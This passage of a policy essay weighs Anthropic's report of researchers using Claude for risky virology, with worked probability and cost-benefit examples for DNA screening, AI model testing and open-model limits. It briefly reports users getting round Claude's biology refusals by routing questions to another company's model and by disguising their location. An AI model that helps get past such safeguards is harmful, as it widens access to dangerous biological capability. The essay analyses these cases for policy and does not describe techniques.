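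### Whether Claude made a difference

Anthropic gives the most detail about this in the bird flu case. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only the company's weakest models. Claude helped with data analysis, ideas for studies and study design. Anthropic judged this help "limited" and mainly clerical, though some readers might not consider study design clerical.

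Anthropic has reasons both to exaggerate Claude's help and to play it down. If Claude had greatly helped someone alter a potential pandemic virus, that would support the company's general warnings about AI, but it would also suggest that its weaker models need better safeguards. Suppose the company was mainly tempted to play the help down. An outsider can then adapt the earlier model of a biased claimant, with *b* as the chance that the company would call the help limited whatever the truth. Help counts as material if it saved the researcher at least a quarter of the time the work would otherwise have taken. Suppose an honest company would say "limited" 90% of the time if the help was small and 20% of the time if it was material.

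| Prior that the help was material | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 21% | 27% |
| 60% | 25% | 49% | 56% |

Anthropic's word matters a lot to someone who thinks the company is unbiased, but very little to one who thinks *b* is 0.8. An outsider who started at 60% because the researcher kept coming back for weeks could reasonably finish near 50%.

AI may have helped more in the orthopoxvirus case. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis and the experimental design. That could save a scientist weeks of writing, but the report doesn't show whether the draft was any good or whether the laboratory work would have gone any faster.

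How much uplift Claude gave also depends on what it is compared with. When Claude refused the chikungunya platform's questions, the software sent them to a competitor's model. If that model's answers were as good as Claude's, AI may have helped the researchers a great deal while Claude gave them almost no uplift. Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't say which model it was or whether it answered.

Other scientists mostly doubt that today's chatbots have made a large difference. Marc Eloit, a retired Institut Pasteur virologist, said he hadn't seen any example from Anthropic that researchers couldn't have achieved without AI, according to Wain-Hobson. Eloit added that AI puts the methods within reach of more people and that the risk of it finding entirely new ones is real. He was judging the same few pages as everyone else, so his agreement with Anthropic about the bird flu case is an expert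 opinion but not new evidence. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, called the effect of current chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited", in the words of enikos.gr's account of a *New York Times* report, but expects specialized biology models to matter more.

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, has been one of the most worried experts. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Esvelt shared some alarming chatbot conversations with The New York Times but considered others too dangerous to share, so outsiders have to take part of his case on trust too. After Anthropic's report, Wain-Hobson credited Esvelt with saying that the cases weren't evidence of an imminent attack, but that experts like him were "very, very worried" because of advancing AI, foreign supply chains for medicines and falling trust in health agencies. A heading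 in Gounder's article uses almost the same words, so the comment may be hers.

### From belief to action

A legislator doesn't need to settle all this before voting. As with the $1 million safeguard in the earlier example, a measure is worth taking if:

*probability that the warning is true × loss averted > cost*

Suppose the expected loss is 100 if a warning is true, and a measure would avert half of it. The measure is worth taking at a cost of 1 if the warning has more than a 2% chance of being true, and at a cost of 40 only if that chance is above 80%.

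Three common proposals fall at very different points on this scale. The costs and effects in the table are again invented, and readers should replace them with their own estimates.

| Measure | Cost | Loss averted if the warning is true | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Mandatory testing of new AI models | 3 | 20 | 15% |
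| Limits on releasing open models | 40 | 50 | 80% |

DNA screening is one of the less burdensome measures because it mostly affects a small number of suppliers, and it would also help against attackers who don't use AI. In the survey of experts described earlier, mandatory screening and stronger AI safeguards together cut the median estimate of the risk by about two-thirds. Screening would probably do less against a state program, which may not need to buy from commercial suppliers.

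Mandatory testing is worth more than the table suggests because its results can guide other decisions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that open models are dangerous enough to justify limits, and that limits would avert a loss of 50 if they are. Imposing the limits without a test would be a mistake, because it would avert an expected loss of 25 at a cost of 40. A perfect test costing 3 would let the legislator impose the limits only when the models are dangerous. She would then have a 50% chance of gaining 10, for an expected gain of 5, or 2 after paying for the test. If the probability of danger were 11%, the expected gain before paying for the test would be only 1.1, so the test wouldn't be worth buying for this purpose. Real tests are imperfect, which lowers these figures.

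Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them. He said the bad news was that those efforts were voluntary and that no US government policy requires developers to test their models for this kind of risk. The chikungunya case supports his point, because if only one company filters biology questions, its users can take them to another.

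Limits on open models are the hardest to justify with this report. All five cases involved Claude, which people can't download. Users who get refusals may turn to open models, but nobody can recall the ones already released. If new limits caused losses of 40 and averted only 10 of the 100, they wouldn't be worthwhile even if the warning were certainly true. If they caused losses of 10 and averted 50, a 20% chance that the warning was true would be enough to justify them.

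Restrictions burden scientists and patients as well as companies. The anonymous biologist in Cremieux's post worries that every developer might have to copy Fable 5's original, very broad biology filters, and that regulation could slow the search for new treatments. The concern is reasonable, though the post carries an advertisement for Mechanize, an AI company. An expert interviewed in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) suggests tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists can use the most sensitive datasets while the public can't. That should hinder research much less than withholding the data from everyone.

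Some defenses are worth having even if the warnings about AI turn out to be wrong. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, in War on the Rocks, argues that the main defense should be the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. Suppose that ability costs 5 and saves 4 in natural outbreaks alone. Reducing the AI risk then has to be worth only the remaining 1, so the required probability falls from 10% to 2%.

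### When the stakes are enormous

On the scale above, the probability of an AI catastrophe matters a great deal, because a 1% probability justifies spending up to 0.5 to avert a loss of 50, while a 10% probability justifies up to 5. Wain-Hobson writes instead that "the percentage doesn't matter", because even 1% would be terrible and would justify putting stops in place.

But he could reply that a loss of 100 is far too small for a catastrophe. If the loss is 1 million and a measure would avert half of it, the measure is worth taking even at a cost of 40 if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.008%. Few people could confidently put the probability below that for any serious warning. It seems anyone who describes a large enough disaster could win every argument without offering evidence.

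This objection identifies a real danger in the method, but an unsupported warning that the claimant would give whether or not it was true does not change the probability. Any measure worth taking after such a warning was already worth taking before it, so the legislator should be able to defend the measure with the public evidence and her own prior, without citing the claimant.

The size of a claimed disaster also affects how believable it is. Anyone can add three zeros to an imagined death toll, but disasters that kill a billion people are much rarer than ones that kill a thousand. Suppose an outsider gives a loss of 100 a probability of 1%, and a loss of 10,000 a probability of 0.001%. The expected losses are 1 and 0.1, so the larger claim justifies less spending. Probabilities don't have to fall this fast, however, and for some dangers the larger disaster may still account for most of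 the expected loss.

Opponents of a measure can also describe enormous losses. If restrictions on biology research delayed a vaccine by a year, and a natural pandemic began during that year, the restrictions could cause millions of deaths. A legislator who acts on any tiny probability of disaster would have to both impose the restrictions and reject them. She has to compare the two probabilities, which requires evidence.

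A warning can still have evidence behind it when the risk is poorly measured. Biological weapons have existed, pandemics have killed millions, and AI models do well on some tests of relevant knowledge. The stakes can give an outsider who can't decide between 0.5% and 5% good reason to support cheap precautions, but they don't make the higher figure any more likely to be right.

### Whether laws may rest on secret evidence

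Legislators often act on information that voters can't see. For example, they vote on spending for intelligence agencies after hearing evidence in closed session. The SecureBio employee who argued with a blogger in 2023 gave laws about spying as another example. If every law needed public evidence, governments couldn't act on some of the most serious threats, because publishing the evidence would help an attacker. They might have to wait for an attack to provide evidence they could publish.

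Supporters can add that relying on companies doesn't avoid the problem, because Anthropic already decides from private evidence which biology questions Claude may answer. Wain-Hobson quotes a worry from the *Science* article that companies like Anthropic can shut down research they think is dangerous. According to Common Dreams, Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on "superintelligent" AI, complained that the country is counting on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. A law would at least leave the decision to people whom voters can remove.

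Critics reply that voters can't tell whether their representatives used the power well. A virologist whose work becomes illegal can't challenge evidence she hasn't seen, and whoever makes the claim usually chooses what legislators see. Secret evidence can also go out of date without anyone outside noticing, so a mistaken law may last for years. Philipp Hennig, a machine learning researcher at the University of Tübingen, called AI companies' ominous references to "internal" findings irritating. He was responding to broader warnings from Anthropic's chief executive and other AI company staff, and said that any large commercial kitchen in Germany has stricter oversight.

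The critics' case gets stronger as a law gets more expensive. A legislator can check how much a proposal depends on secret evidence by giving that evidence a likelihood ratio of 1 and repeating the calculation. Suppose the public evidence alone gives a warning a 5% chance of being right. A 2% chance is enough to justify DNA screening, so she can vote for it without relying on the secret file and can explain her vote in public.

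In the example, limits on open models require a probability of 80%. To raise the probability from 5% to 80%, the secret evidence would have to multiply the odds by 76. Even a claimant that never missed a real danger would have to raise false alarms in no more than about 1.3% of harmless cases for its word to raise the odds that much. No company or agency in this debate has a public record that could show such accuracy. Legislators could read the secret evidence themselves, but they would need help from experts the claimant hadn't chosen, and those experts make mistakes too.

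A law that imposes little burden can reasonably rest partly on secret evidence, especially if it expires after a few years unless legislators renew it, but a burdensome law should rest mainly on evidence that its opponents have had a chance to test. Casar's proposed ban would be among the most burdensome measures, but the best-supported claims in Anthropic's report are that some scientists disguised their location and that their research had more than one possible use.
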